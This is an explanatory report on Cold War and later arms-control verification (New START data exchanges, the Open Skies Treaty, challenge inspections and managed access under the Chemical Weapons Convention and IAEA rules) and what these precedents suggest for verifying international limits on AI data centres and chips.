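Telemetry is the stream of measurements that a missile radios to its engineers during a test flight, such as its acceleration and fuel use. Foreign ships, aircraft and ground stations can often pick it up. Analysts can use it to estimate how much a missile can carry, because acceleration equals thrust divided by mass. For example, if the last stage of a missile weighs 2,000 kilograms and its engine pushes with a force of 4,000 newtons, it accelerates at 2 metres per second squared. If the acceleration rises to 2.2 after the stage releases a warhead, the remaining mass is about 1,820 kilograms, so the warhead weighed about 180.

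In the 1970s the Soviet Union began to encrypt some of this data. SALT II prohibited encryption only where it impeded verification of the treaty. General Edward Rowny, a member of the American delegation who became a critic of the treaty, called this a "Catch 22" in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*. He said the Soviets promised not to encrypt data covered by the treaty's provisions, then refused to include the data the Americans wanted in those provisions. The Americans also had a secret to protect, because naming the signals they needed would have revealed which ones they could intercept. Ronald Reagan cited encryption among the violations when he abandoned the SALT II limits in 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

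START I solved the problem by requiring each side to share its missile-test data. Except in a limited number of tests, the treaty banned encryption, jamming and other ways of denying access to the data. After each flight, the testing state also handed over the recordings and the information needed to interpret them. The Americans no longer had to say what they could intercept, because they were entitled to the data.

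New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010, required less disclosure than START I. It had no general ban on encryption. The two sides exchanged telemetry recordings from an equal number of launches, up to five a year each, and the testing state chose which ones. START I had limited the total weight that a side's missiles could carry, and telemetry was good evidence of that. New START had no such limit, so it had little need for the data. The negotiators had cut disclosure roughly in line with what there was to verify, which would also be a good rule for AI.

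### How a declaration and a spot check reinforce each other

According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, New START limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers, deployed or not. The European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty* says the parties exchanged full data twice a year and could each carry out up to 18 short-notice inspections. buzb.uz's *New START expires* reports more than 300 inspections and 25,000 notifications over ten years, or about seven notifications a day.

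Each missile and bomber had a unique identifier, usually its production number. When a missile left a factory for a base, its owner notified the other side and both updated their records. Inspectors at the base could then check the missile's number against those records. An unlisted missile would be strong evidence of cheating, even if the country's total was well under the limit. To hide a missile safely, a state would have to keep it away from every declared base, with separate storage, transport and crews, and foreign satellites might notice any of these.

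The declaration is just as important for warheads. New START let each side decide how many warheads to put on each missile, as long as the national total stayed within the limit, so an inspector who found three warheads on a missile would have learned very little from the count alone. But before the inspectors chose a missile, the host had to tell them how many warheads were on every deployed missile at the base. If the host had declared one warhead on that missile and the inspectors counted three, the declaration was false.

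A few random checks a year can catch large-scale cheating, but they will probably miss a few extra warheads, which would hardly change the nuclear balance. Suppose that a state has 400 deployed missiles and has secretly put extra warheads on 40 of them. If inspectors pick one missile at random on each of ten visits a year, their chance of catching at least one false entry is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, in one year and about 96% over three. If the state has cheated on only four missiles, the chance in one year is about 10%. Spot checks work only if the host cannot guess the choice or switch warheads after learning of it, which is why inspections came at short notice.

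### What stayed between the two governments

A state could give data to its rival without making it public. Under START I, either side could publish the starting figures from September 1990, but not the coordinates or diagrams of sites. New START let each party publish data about its own forces and the main totals for both sides. Coordinates, site diagrams and unique identifiers stayed confidential unless a joint commission agreed to release them, so Russia had details of American missile bases that the American public did not.

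Neither side gave the other its warhead designs, its targets or the positions of its submarines at sea. The treaties also left out the total stock of warheads, including those in storage. In the mid-1990s Washington proposed a confidential exchange of data on warhead stockpiles and nuclear material, but Russia broke off the talks.

### Suspension and expiry

Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in New START, though it said it would keep to the limits. *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now* (Drozdenko, 2026) describes the move as an attempt to discourage American aid to Ukraine. The United States responded by withholding its own six-monthly data and then its notifications.

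Because of this loss, the American government could judge only that Russia "may have" gone slightly over the warhead limit during parts of 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Inspections and a current declaration would have given it a much better chance of finding out whether Russia had.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to observe its main limits for another year, without verification. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that the United States never formally replied. Donald Trump called for a better treaty. On 11 February the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

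Nothing comparable has replaced New START. At the end of September the Kremlin was still complaining that negotiations should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their statement contained no steps towards limits (Arms Control Today, 2026, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*) and no timetable (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). Under a separate 1988 agreement that did not depend on New START, Washington and Moscow warn each other of ballistic missile launches, but these warnings reveal nothing about the size of either force.

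### Why these exchanges were acceptable

Governments could defend disclosure at home because it was reciprocal. Russian politicians later called START I treacherous and were humiliated by the sight of American inspectors at the gates of the missile factory in Votkinsk. The Luxembourg Forum answers that Soviet inspectors were posted at a plant in Magna, Utah, on the same terms. But reciprocity also meant that when one side stopped, the other did too, and in 2023 the exchange collapsed within months. Reciprocity is less attractive to a country with smaller forces, which may feel that it has more to lose by showing them. Chinese officials have long said that the United States and Russia should cut their arsenals first, although Xi did not repeat this in Shenzhen.

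Exchanging data was also easier because the treaties covered objects that outsiders could count. An inspector can count three warheads without knowing how they work. The exchanges were most extensive for silos, missiles and bombers, and Moscow handed over performance data only when a treaty limit depended on it.

A state also gives up less by disclosing what its rival already knows. By 1979 the Soviet Union was largely confirming what American satellites had photographed. When the Americans tried to adjust the definition of a new type of missile during the START I talks, Soviet experts realised that Washington already knew about a mobile missile they were developing. But nobody could photograph the warhead stockpile, and Russia kept it secret. The SS-20 missiles in storage were an exception, which Moscow declared after it had already agreed to destroy them all.

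Confidentiality mattered most for locations, which would have been useful to third countries and embarrassing if newspapers had printed them. It let both governments give an enemy information they would not have published. This depended on each side keeping the other's information secret, and for the most part both did.

By these tests, a list of large AI data centres would be easier to exchange than a national total of AI chips. The US estimate of China's chips is probably much rougher than its count of Soviet silos was, so a truthful total would reveal more.

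## What did agreed overflights reveal, and would they work for data centres?

In an agreed overflight, the host state lets a foreign aircraft cross its territory and take photographs under rules that both sides have negotiated. The United States first proposed such flights in 1955 and Russia accepted them in a 1992 treaty, but both countries have since left it. The treaty is a useful precedent for AI because the largest data centres, like missile silos, are big enough to photograph from the air.

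### Eisenhower's offer

On 21 July 1955, at a summit in Geneva, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange blueprints of their military establishments and let each other's aircraft photograph their whole territory without limit. His stated purpose was to guard against surprise attack, but *Open Skies*, a study of the proposal, says he also wanted to lift the secrecy around Soviet military activity.

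The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev called Eisenhower's Open Skies plan an "espionage plot", according to *Eisenhower presents his Open Skies plan*, a popular history. The terms were equal, but Moscow believed the Americans had more to gain, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021) explains. Anyone could learn a lot about American bases from maps, newspapers and congressional hearings, while the Soviet Union kept whole towns off its maps. Flights would also have shown that Soviet forces were weaker than Khrushchev claimed. Eisenhower later said he had known Moscow would refuse.

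In October Washington tried to make the offer fairer by proposing to extend the flights to other countries, which would have exposed American bases overseas, but the Soviet side rejected that too, according to a chronology in an archive run by the human rights group ICAAD. The following summer American U-2 spy planes began photographing the Soviet Union without permission.

Khrushchev's refusal to allow overflights hid Soviet weakness as well as strength. A government with fewer AI chips than its rival believed might also refuse inspection to hide its weakness.

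### Why Moscow changed its mind

President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in May 1989. By then the United States and the Soviet Union had been photographing each other from space for almost thirty years, so aircraft would reveal little new. The Cold War was also ending, and governments in Europe wanted to reduce the risk of an accidental clash. Negotiators met in Ottawa and Budapest in 1990 and finished the treaty in Vienna. The Soviet Union broke up before they finished, and Russia was among the states that signed in Helsinki on 24 March 1992. The treaty took effect on 1 January 2002.

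Moscow had therefore accepted flights once they no longer threatened many secrets. That also limited what the flights could add. In 1992, most American analysts thought Washington would learn little from the treaty that it had not already learned from its satellites.

### How a flight worked

The *Treaty on Open Skies* (1992) set a yearly quota of flights that each state had to accept, because no government wanted a rival flying over its territory every week. The Federation of American Scientists' *Quotas and Maximum Flight Distances* gives quotas of 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, 12 each for Germany and Ukraine, and two for Portugal. No state could use more than half of another's quota.

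A state planning an overflight had to give at least 72 hours' notice before arriving, naming the crew, the aircraft and the airport of entry. The visitors submitted their flight plan only after arriving, then had to wait another 24 hours before take-off unless the host agreed to less. The host therefore had at least four days' warning of the flight and about one day's warning of the route. That was enough time to move a secret aircraft into a hangar or pause an exercise, but not to hide a new airfield.

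A foreign aircraft might carry hidden equipment, so the host could insist on supplying its own. The host then had to fit it with every type of sensor the treaty allowed, at the full permitted quality, and the visitors could inspect the sensors before the flight. If the visitors brought their own aircraft, the host could inspect it.

The treaty allowed four types of sensor and limited the ground resolution of each, meaning the smallest distance at which two objects appear separate. The limit was 30 centimetres for photographs and video, 50 centimetres for infrared images, which show heat, and three metres for radar. Aircraft had to fly high enough to respect these limits. Every type of sensor had to be commercially available to all members, and any member could take part in certifying an aircraft and its sensors before their first use. The Congressional Research Service says that cameras with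 a resolution of 30 centimetres could monitor industrial plants, airports and railways but could not pick out sensitive details of electronic equipment.

Other rules stopped the crew from collecting anything extra. Covers that opened only from the outside blocked the sensors on the way to and from the host country. The crew could not record radio signals, circle over a site or, without the host's agreement, cross the same point twice. When the visitors flew their own aircraft, the host could put monitors on board, normally one at each sensor station. The images had to stay on the aircraft until it landed, and both sides were present when the crew sealed the film.

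Each side then got a copy, so the host knew exactly what its rival had seen. Any other member could buy copies, which helped countries without satellites.

The host could not refuse a flight on grounds of secrecy. It could block a flight that broke the treaty's rules, but had to explain this in writing to every member. It could also ask for changes because of the weather, the state of an airfield or flight safety, but the changes could not put any part of its territory out of view. The treaty had no equivalent to the Pentagon's exclusion of defence sites from nuclear inspections. It protected secrets by limiting the camera instead of closing off places, so it left no region where a state could safely hide an army.

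### What the flights achieved, and why both powers left

Treaty members had flown 836 missions by the end of 2011, according to the OSCE, the European security organisation that hosts the treaty's commission, and about 1,500 by October 2019. The United States flew over Russia nearly three times as often as Russia flew over the United States. In 2014 Ukraine invited extra flights to monitor the area along its border with Russia. Images from those flights could go to every member, while photographs from an American spy satellite could have been shared only if the United States was willing to release them.

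The main disputes concerned places that Russia had reasons to hide. In 2014 it limited each flight over Kaliningrad, a heavily armed Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres. Moscow said a Polish flight had endangered civil aviation. The limit meant that no single flight could cover the whole territory, and other members regarded the limit as a breach.

The other dispute was about who owned a border. The treaty kept aircraft ten kilometres away from the border of any state that had not joined it. Davis explains in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies* that Russia used this rule from 2010 to bar flights near Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two regions of Georgia that it treats as independent countries. The United States and others rejected that argument because Georgia was a member. Georgia stopped accepting Russian flights in 2012. The treaty's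 commission decides by consensus, so in 2018 this dispute between two members prevented the whole group from agreeing on the year's quotas, and no regular flights took place.

In September 2019 Russia refused to let an American and Canadian crew fly over a large military exercise, citing flight safety and saying that the Americans had turned down another slot. The Open Skies Treaty gave Russia no right to keep the exercise secret, but the safety objection had the same effect, and the other members could not easily tell whether it was genuine.

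The United States had imposed limits of its own in 2017, when it restricted the length of Russian flights over Hawaii and stopped Russian crews from staying overnight at two air bases. It had raised concerns in its yearly compliance reports since 2005, but first formally found Russia in violation in 2018. SWP (2020), a German research institute, says that NATO allies shared the American concerns, although only Georgia called the Russian restrictions a substantial breach.

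Donald Trump's administration announced in May 2020 that the United States would leave the Open Skies Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect that November. The Moscow Times (2020) quotes Secretary of State Mike Pompeo as saying that Russia appeared to use the images to help target "critical infrastructure" with precision weapons. Some American officers worried that the flights filled gaps in Russia's satellite coverage. But commercial satellites offered sharper photographs than the treaty's cameras, so Russia could still get such pictures after the United States left.

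Russia then asked the remaining members not to pass images to Washington, and said that it expected to keep flying over American bases in their countries. They refused. The rule on sharing copies had helped make the treaty attractive, but once the United States had left, Russia had to worry that Washington would still get the images. Russia announced its withdrawal in January 2021, blaming what its foreign ministry called the "fictitious pretext" for the American exit (The Moscow Times, 2021). Vladimir Putin signed the withdrawal bill that June (Isachenkov, 2021), and Russia left in December.

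The treaty still has 32 members, according to the OSCE's *Open Skies Consultative Commission*, and flights continue, though they mostly let friendly governments watch each other. Germany took part in twelve observation and training flights in 2025, over countries such as Norway, Canada, Romania and Georgia, according to a government report to the Bundestag, the German parliament. None crossed Russia or Belarus. Belarus remains a member but has no observation aircraft or trained crews, and its foreign ministry says that NATO countries declined to discuss leasing it a plane. A ministry official also said that the two big withdrawals cut the treaty's area by 80%, according to *MFA* (2025), a report by the Belarusian state news agency BelTA.

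### Estimating a data centre's size from above

Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, which its cooling equipment has to remove. That equipment usually stands on the roof or beside the building, where a camera can see it. An analyst can count the cooling units, estimate how much heat they can remove, and from that estimate roughly how much power the site can use. The analyst can then check the result against the site's substations, power lines and backup generators. Epoch AI, a research group, combines this use of satellite images with building permits and company announcements to estimate the power and computing capacity of many of the largest AI sites.

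To estimate how many chips a site can run, the analyst divides its power by the power each chip needs. The 10,000 H100s in the earlier example drew about 14 megawatts including cooling, or 1.4 kilowatts each. A site with 140 megawatts could therefore run about 100,000 H100s, with a combined peak speed of about 10²⁰ FLOP a second. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) say in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that regulatory proposals often use 10²⁰ as a threshold for cluster capacity. A 140-megawatt site would be hard to hide from an ordinary commercial satellite.

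This estimate has a wide margin of error. If the chips are a newer type that does twice as much work per watt, the same building can hold twice the computing power and look no different from above. The machines might not be AI chips at all, because ordinary cloud servers also need power and cooling. Owners install spare cooling and often fill a building in stages, so the equipment outside gives a rough upper limit on what the building contains. Construction is easier to follow, because an analyst who compares images taken months apart can see when a site doubles in size, whatever the owner announces.

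Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, call infrared imaging particularly promising for finding concealed data centres, because the heat from chips is difficult to mask. They drew on earlier research and expert interviews, and did not test the method on real sites. Infrared cameras measure surface temperature, and many cooling towers evaporate water, which removes a great deal of heat without making the tower very hot. A warm roof is good evidence that a site is operating, but estimating the site's power use from that temperature is much less certain.

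Wasil and colleagues also suggest monitoring electricity. An inspector with a meter on the supply line could estimate the amount of computation from the energy used, though they accept that this may catch only large violations. Without the host's permission, the data would have to come from spying on the grid. Meter readings also could not be used to reliably distinguish a forbidden training run from a month of heavy customer use.

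Evasion gets much easier as sites get smaller. A thousand H100s need about 1.4 megawatts, roughly as much as a large hospital. At 40% of peak speed, they would take about 290 days to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the training ceiling that Al Ramiah and colleagues mention. From the air, such a cluster in a converted warehouse would look like any other heavily air-conditioned warehouse. Overhead images therefore cannot verify a cap at that level unless inspectors also have the records or visits needed to find undeclared chips.

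A determined state could also hide a large site. Wasil and colleagues list building underground, pumping the waste heat into a lake or river, and building next to a power station, where heat and heavy cables attract no attention. But satellites can photograph the spoil from digging, as they once photographed silos, and warm water may show up in infrared images. Analysts would still have to know where to look, and a large country has many power stations.

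### Would agreed flights add anything?

On the sharpness of the images, the treaty's aircraft now have only one clear advantage:

| Type of image | Best resolution the treaty allows | Commercial satellites |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 30 centimetres | About 25 centimetres |
| Infrared | 50 centimetres | About 3.5 metres |
| Radar | 3 metres | About 25 centimetres |

The satellite figure for photographs comes from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and the infrared figure comes from images that the British firm SatVu offered in 2023. At a resolution of 50 centimetres, an analyst could see which cooling units on a roof were warm, and so whether half of a data centre was idle. At 3.5 metres, neighbouring units may blur together. A host with four days' warning could easily remove even this advantage by pausing its chips until the aircraft had gone. A one-day pause would lengthen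 a 90-day training run by about 1%.

Satellites are also better at finding undeclared sites, because they pass over often, without notice and without a quota. Aircraft can fly below cloud and at times the visitors choose, but 42 flights a year would cover little of a country the size of China.

Flights could add evidence that both sides accept. In a dispute over satellite photographs, the host can say that a rival government doctored or misread the image, and the accuser may not want to reveal how good its best satellites are. If the film comes from an agreed camera, with the host's monitor on board and a copy given to the host, the two sides can dispute only its interpretation. Commercial images can partly serve this purpose, but governments can restrict the companies that sell them. In March 2025 the United States cut off Ukraine's access to some commercial satellite images for several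 days.

China never joined Open Skies, and a treaty that opened its whole territory would conflict with its secrecy rules on aerial images of military zones. The United States would object to Chinese crews flying over its bases, given its reasons for leaving Open Skies. For AI, the two countries could agree to a much narrower arrangement, in which the host flies its own aircraft over declared data centres only, with the other side's representatives and a certified infrared camera on board. These flights could show whether a site that a state had promised to close was still giving off heat, if the host had hours of notice instead of days.

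Even that would take a lot of diplomacy to get a few photographs, most of which both countries could take from space. A wider agreement would be more worthwhile, because most governments have no reconnaissance satellites and would otherwise have to rely on images from the United States, China or a company that one of them could pressure.

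## How does managed access let inspectors into a secret site?

An aerial photograph can show that a data centre is running, but someone has to go inside to see which machines it holds. Arms controllers developed managed access for inspecting sites that also contain secrets. The host may cover or limit what inspectors see, but must help them answer the question that prompted the inspection. For most of the Cold War the Soviet Union would not have considered this arrangement, because it regarded foreign inspectors as licensed spies.

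### Inspectors enter the Soviet Union

The first breakthrough came in Stockholm in September 1986, when 35 European and North American states agreed to give each other 42 days' notice of large military manoeuvres. If one state suspected another of holding manoeuvres it had not announced, it could demand an inspection that the host could not refuse. The host had to answer within 24 hours and admit up to four inspectors within 36 hours. The inspectors then had 48 hours to inspect from the ground, the air or both. No state had to accept more than three inspections a year.

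Hosts could still keep inspectors out of military installations and other sensitive places. In return, they agreed to keep the restricted areas few and small, and not to use them to hide manoeuvres. The restrictions did little to hinder the inspectors, because they were looking for forces of 13,000 soldiers or more, which are visible from a road. American officers carried out the first inspection of a Soviet exercise, near Minsk, in August 1987. The arms control researcher Amy Smithson wrote in her 1999 essay *Still Rudderless* that the early visits were tense and followed the rules strictly.

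The INF Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987, let inspectors into missile bases. A Soviet officer quoted by the Federation of American Scientists counted 108 American inspections in the first six weeks. In May 1991, American inspectors watched the Soviet Union eliminate the last of its 654 SS-20 missiles, according to Harahan's official history, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*.

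Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could look inside a building, vehicle or container only if it was big enough to hold a banned missile. This put most offices, laboratories and filing cabinets off limits, and the host did not have to argue about each one. An AI chip fits in a suitcase, so a size rule for single chips would let inspectors open nearly any cupboard in the country. The rule might work for clusters of a thousand chips, which need racks, heavy power cables and cooling.

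Each side could also post inspectors permanently at the gates of one of the other's missile plants. The Soviet team went to Magna in Utah. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Americans, up to 30 at a time, went to Votkinsk, a closed city more than 1,000 kilometres inside the Soviet Union. The plant there had assembled SS-20s, which the treaty banned, and was still making the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages, so a banned stage could have left the plant in an SS-25 canister.

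The Americans could occasionally have a canister opened, and they installed a large machine to X-ray the rail cars that carried the missiles. The machine imaged only two thin slices of each canister to protect the SS-25's design, Smithson explains. The Soviets still had concerns, and in March 1990 a missile left the plant without an X-ray. Lifflander (2015) calls this a rare low point in carrying out the treaty. By the end of the month the two sides had agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without reducing what the treaty allowed the machine to do, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

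### Washington changes its mind

In 1984 Vice-President George Bush went to Geneva with a draft treaty banning chemical weapons. It would have allowed inspections anywhere, at any time, with no right of refusal, which Smithson says shocked other governments. The Soviet Union accepted compulsory challenge inspections in August 1987.

By then American officials were reconsidering their demand in the INF talks for the right to inspect suspect sites anywhere on Soviet territory. As Moscow became more willing to accept it, American intelligence agencies and defence companies had to consider that Soviet inspectors could demand entry to their own buildings. In August 1987 Washington dropped the demand and settled for inspecting sites on an agreed list. It argued that a complete ban needed less checking, because seeing a single missile would prove a violation. The argument was reasonable, but it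 had applied equally when Washington first made the demand.

The chemical weapons talks moved in the same direction, but more slowly. In July 1991 the United States, with Australia, Britain and Japan, proposed that the host should be able to limit what inspectors saw. The final text, finished in 1992, still barred the host from refusing an inspection but listed many ways it could protect itself.

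The Americans may have found it easier to propose unlimited inspection when they expected Moscow to refuse, as with Eisenhower's offer of overflights. An American or Chinese offer of "anywhere, anytime" inspection of AI data centres would deserve the same suspicion, at least until the government making it had consulted its own military and companies.

### A challenge inspection, hour by hour

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) runs its inspections. Article IX of the convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, lets any member request an inspection of any place in another member's territory, whether or not the host has declared it. The request must name the suspected breach and include the information behind the suspicion.

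The inspection goes ahead unless the OPCW's Executive Council stops it within 12 hours because the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Stopping it takes 31 votes, three quarters of the Council's 41 members, and neither the accuser nor the host can take part in the decision. Even a host with many allies on the Council would find it hard to block a request.

The rest of the timetable is in Part X of the convention's Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. For a site that the host has not declared, the limits are:

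| Time | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before the inspectors land | The host learns which site they want to see |
| 12 hours after landing | The host has begun recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours after landing | The host has accepted the requested perimeter or proposed another |
| 36 hours after landing | The host has brought the inspectors to the site |
| 108 hours after landing | The inspectors are inside the perimeter |
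| 84 hours after access begins | The inspection ends, unless the host agrees to extend it |
| 20 days after the inspection | The host has received the draft report |

The accuser draws a perimeter around the area to be inspected, at least ten metres outside any building. If the host objects, it can propose a different perimeter, but only one that encloses the whole of the original area. If the two sides cannot agree within 72 hours of the inspectors' arrival at the site, the host's perimeter is used. The host can therefore delay the inspectors and keep them farther away at first, but it must still give them access inside the accuser's perimeter.

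A host that used all the time allowed could keep inspectors out for five days after learning which site they wanted, and chemists could move a lot in that time. But the inspectors can start work outside as soon as they arrive. They may photograph the exits, search departing vehicles (subject to managed access), and take air and soil samples in a strip up to 50 metres wide around the site. Even a thorough clean-up may leave traces of chemicals in the drains.

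These arrangements would work less well for an AI treaty. Inspectors may not search people leaving the site or their private cars. That hardly matters for tonnes of nerve agent, but somebody could carry out a model's weights on a portable drive. Operators could also stop a forbidden training run and delete its records well within five days.

No inspector may be a national of either the accusing or the accused state. Under this rule, a treaty between the United States and China alone would need inspectors from other countries. The accuser can propose an observer, whom the host may reject, but the final report has to record the refusal.

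### What the host may cover

Part X lists protective measures the host can use. The host may remove papers from offices, cover displays, stores and equipment, log off computers and switch off instruments that display data. It can limit sample analysis to checking whether banned chemicals, the chemicals used to make them or their breakdown products are present. At a rocket-fuel plant, for example, a full analysis might reveal the recipe for the fuel.

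The host can also ask inspectors to choose a certain number or percentage of the buildings, or of the rooms in a sensitive building, instead of seeing them all. In exceptional cases it may admit only individual inspectors to part of a site. The convention gives these as examples, so a host can propose others.

If the host gives less than full access, it must make "every reasonable effort" to settle the concern by other means, and it must do the same for each object it has covered. Part X suggests lifting part of a cover or letting inspectors look into a room from the doorway.

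Suppose an accuser suspects an air base of filling bombs with nerve agent in a hangar that also contains a secret aircraft. The host could drape the aircraft, let one inspector look in from the door, and then let the team test the air and drains only for nerve agents. Bomb-filling needs tanks, pumps and strong ventilation, so the inspector would have a fair chance of noticing the equipment without learning the aircraft's shape. This works because the secret is separate from the suspected violation, so the host can hide the aircraft while showing that no one is filling bombs there.

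Inspectors must also start with the least intrusive methods and may not collect information clearly unrelated to the accusation. The host can ask the OPCW not to circulate unrelated secrets that appear in the draft report. But the final report must include the inspectors' assessment of how far the host cooperated.

The convention also lets the host take account of its constitutional rules on property and searches, which is why an American judge can be involved. It forbids the host from using those rules or national security to conceal a breach. American law goes further than the convention by letting the president refuse an inspection altogether.

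### Managed access in the nuclear treaties

The IAEA's Additional Protocol, adopted in 1997, has its own form of managed access. The host can request managed access to keep information about making nuclear weapons from spreading, to meet safety or security requirements, or to protect commercial secrets. The arrangements must not prevent the agency from establishing that a place has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. Apart from an item on sampling, the measures that the United States agreed with the agency in 1998 repeat the chemical convention's list almost word for word, including the covers and the logged-off computers.

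The IAEA can seek access without one state first accusing another. It normally gives 24 hours' notice, but two hours can be enough for a building on a site its inspectors are already visiting. Kerr and Nikitin (2017), in *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, point out that the rules also allow access to military facilities.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 sets more definite limits for the host. Its inspectors could search up to 1,000 square kilometres for signs of an underground explosion. The host could declare restricted-access sites there, each no larger than four square kilometres and together no larger than 50, a twentieth of the largest search area. The host would still have to help settle any question about those sites by other means.

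| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Additional Protocol | Test ban treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start an inspection | Any member, unless 31 of 41 Council members object | The agency | A member, if 30 of 51 Council members agree |
| What the host may protect | Anything unrelated to chemical weapons | Weapon-related information, security and commercial secrets | Sites up to 4 km² each and 50 km² in total |
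| Use so far | None by July 2025 | Regular | None, because the treaty is not in force |

Limits on the size of exceptions would have to be much tighter for AI. Four square kilometres is a small exception when inspectors are looking for a nuclear explosion, which shakes the ground and can release radioactive gas well beyond the test site. The same area would completely cover most data centres.

### Centrifuges behind screens

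Centrifuge plants resemble the AI problem more closely, because the machines themselves are secret and inspectors need to know how the host is using them. The centrifuges spin uranium gas to concentrate the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The same machines can produce uranium with 3 to 5% of this isotope, which most power reactors use, or about 90%, which bombs normally use.

The owners of centrifuge technology were reluctant to let inspectors see it, because anyone who could examine a centrifuge closely might learn how to build one. In the Hexapartite Safeguards Project, which ended in 1983, the United States, Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Australia worked out a solution with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear authority. Inspectors could make a limited number of unannounced visits to the centrifuge halls each year, and the operator had up to two hours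 to let them in.

Inspectors went in to look at the pipes connecting the centrifuges. To make bomb-grade uranium, an operator would normally have to connect the centrifuges differently or add equipment for feeding and collecting the gas, and would have trouble removing all of it in the two hours before inspectors entered. The inside of each centrifuge, where most of the secrets were, stayed in its casing. Since the 1990s the IAEA has also wiped surfaces in enrichment plants and sent the cloths to laboratories, because tiny particles of uranium can reveal how highly it was enriched.

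In 2004 Brazil tested how much a host could hide by putting screens around the centrifuges at its new plant in Resende. Its navy had developed the centrifuges, and Brazil said that it was protecting valuable technology. Some American analysts suspected that the screens hid a copied design or parts from the black market. Others worried that Iran would ask for the same treatment. The IAEA wanted to see enough to confirm that the plant matched its declared design.

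After months of negotiation, Brazil agreed to let inspectors see the pipes, valves and connections around the centrifuges, but not the machines themselves. Inspectors could also measure the uranium going in and coming out. This access gave them decent evidence that Brazil was not diverting uranium or enriching it beyond the declared level. It gave weaker evidence of how good the centrifuges were, and so of how quickly Brazil could make bomb material if it ever decided to. The agreement did not settle the suspicions about where the centrifuge design came from, but inspectors did not need to know that to check how the uranium was used.

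An AI inspector might similarly accept a covered chip if its cables and power supply were enough to tell what it could be doing. But inspectors would probably find less evidence in a data centre than in a centrifuge hall. Rewiring a centrifuge hall takes time and leaves visible traces, while an operator can switch a cluster of chips from customer service to training with a software command.

### What trial inspections found

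Governments have also tested managed access on themselves. In 1967 an American exercise called Field Test 34 sent mock inspectors to the plants where the United States dismantled nuclear weapons. The organisers mixed fake weapons with real ones and gave teams different degrees of access. Teams that saw more were better at spotting fakes, but they also learned more classified information. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off, and no level of access tested in the exercise avoided it.

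Britain began practice challenge inspections in the late 1980s, while states were still negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention. British officials acted as both inspectors and hosts at military sites, some of them highly sensitive, and the government reported the results to the Geneva conference. The government concluded that a host that planned ahead could protect its secrets by covering sensitive items and limiting access, and still show that it had no chemical weapons. The trials helped persuade other governments that they could accept challenge inspections.

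From 2007, British and Norwegian specialists used a mock weapon to practise checking the dismantling of a nuclear warhead. In one exercise Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played the nuclear-armed host, and the British played the foreign inspectors. This meant British weapons experts could experience the frustration of having someone else decide what they were allowed to see.

These trials are better evidence about whether managed access protects secrets than about whether it catches cheating. The host's own security staff can judge afterwards whether an inspector learned something secret. But most hosts in the trials were not trying to hide a real violation, and none faced the consequences of being caught. Inspectors who share a language and an alliance with their hosts are also likely to get more help than Chinese inspectors would in Nevada.

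### The inspection nobody requested

As of July 2025, no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention had requested a challenge inspection in its 28 years, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). For years the United States accused Iran of breaking the convention but did not request an inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have used the procedure in April 2018 instead of launching airstrikes against Syria.

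Sudan is the latest candidate for a challenge inspection. Its army, which has been fighting the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces since April 2023, is accused of dropping chlorine in 2024, which the Sudanese authorities deny. In *Disturbing Reports of Sudan's Military Using Chlorine Gas*, Human Rights Watch called in October 2025 for an investigation that included a challenge inspection. Several states asked Sudan for clarification instead, the OPCW told The National (2026). The Executive Council was still examining the allegations at the end of November 2026, according to allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026).

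Evidence gathered from outside Sudan has not been conclusive. Former OPCW officials interviewed eight witnesses in Nairobi and found credible signs that people had been exposed to toxic chemicals, but could not establish that chemical weapons were the cause. Experts consulted by The Washington Post found documents on an alleged stockpile credible, allAfrica reports, but said a definite answer would require access to the sites and witnesses. A challenge inspection could provide that access, if the fighting allowed it.

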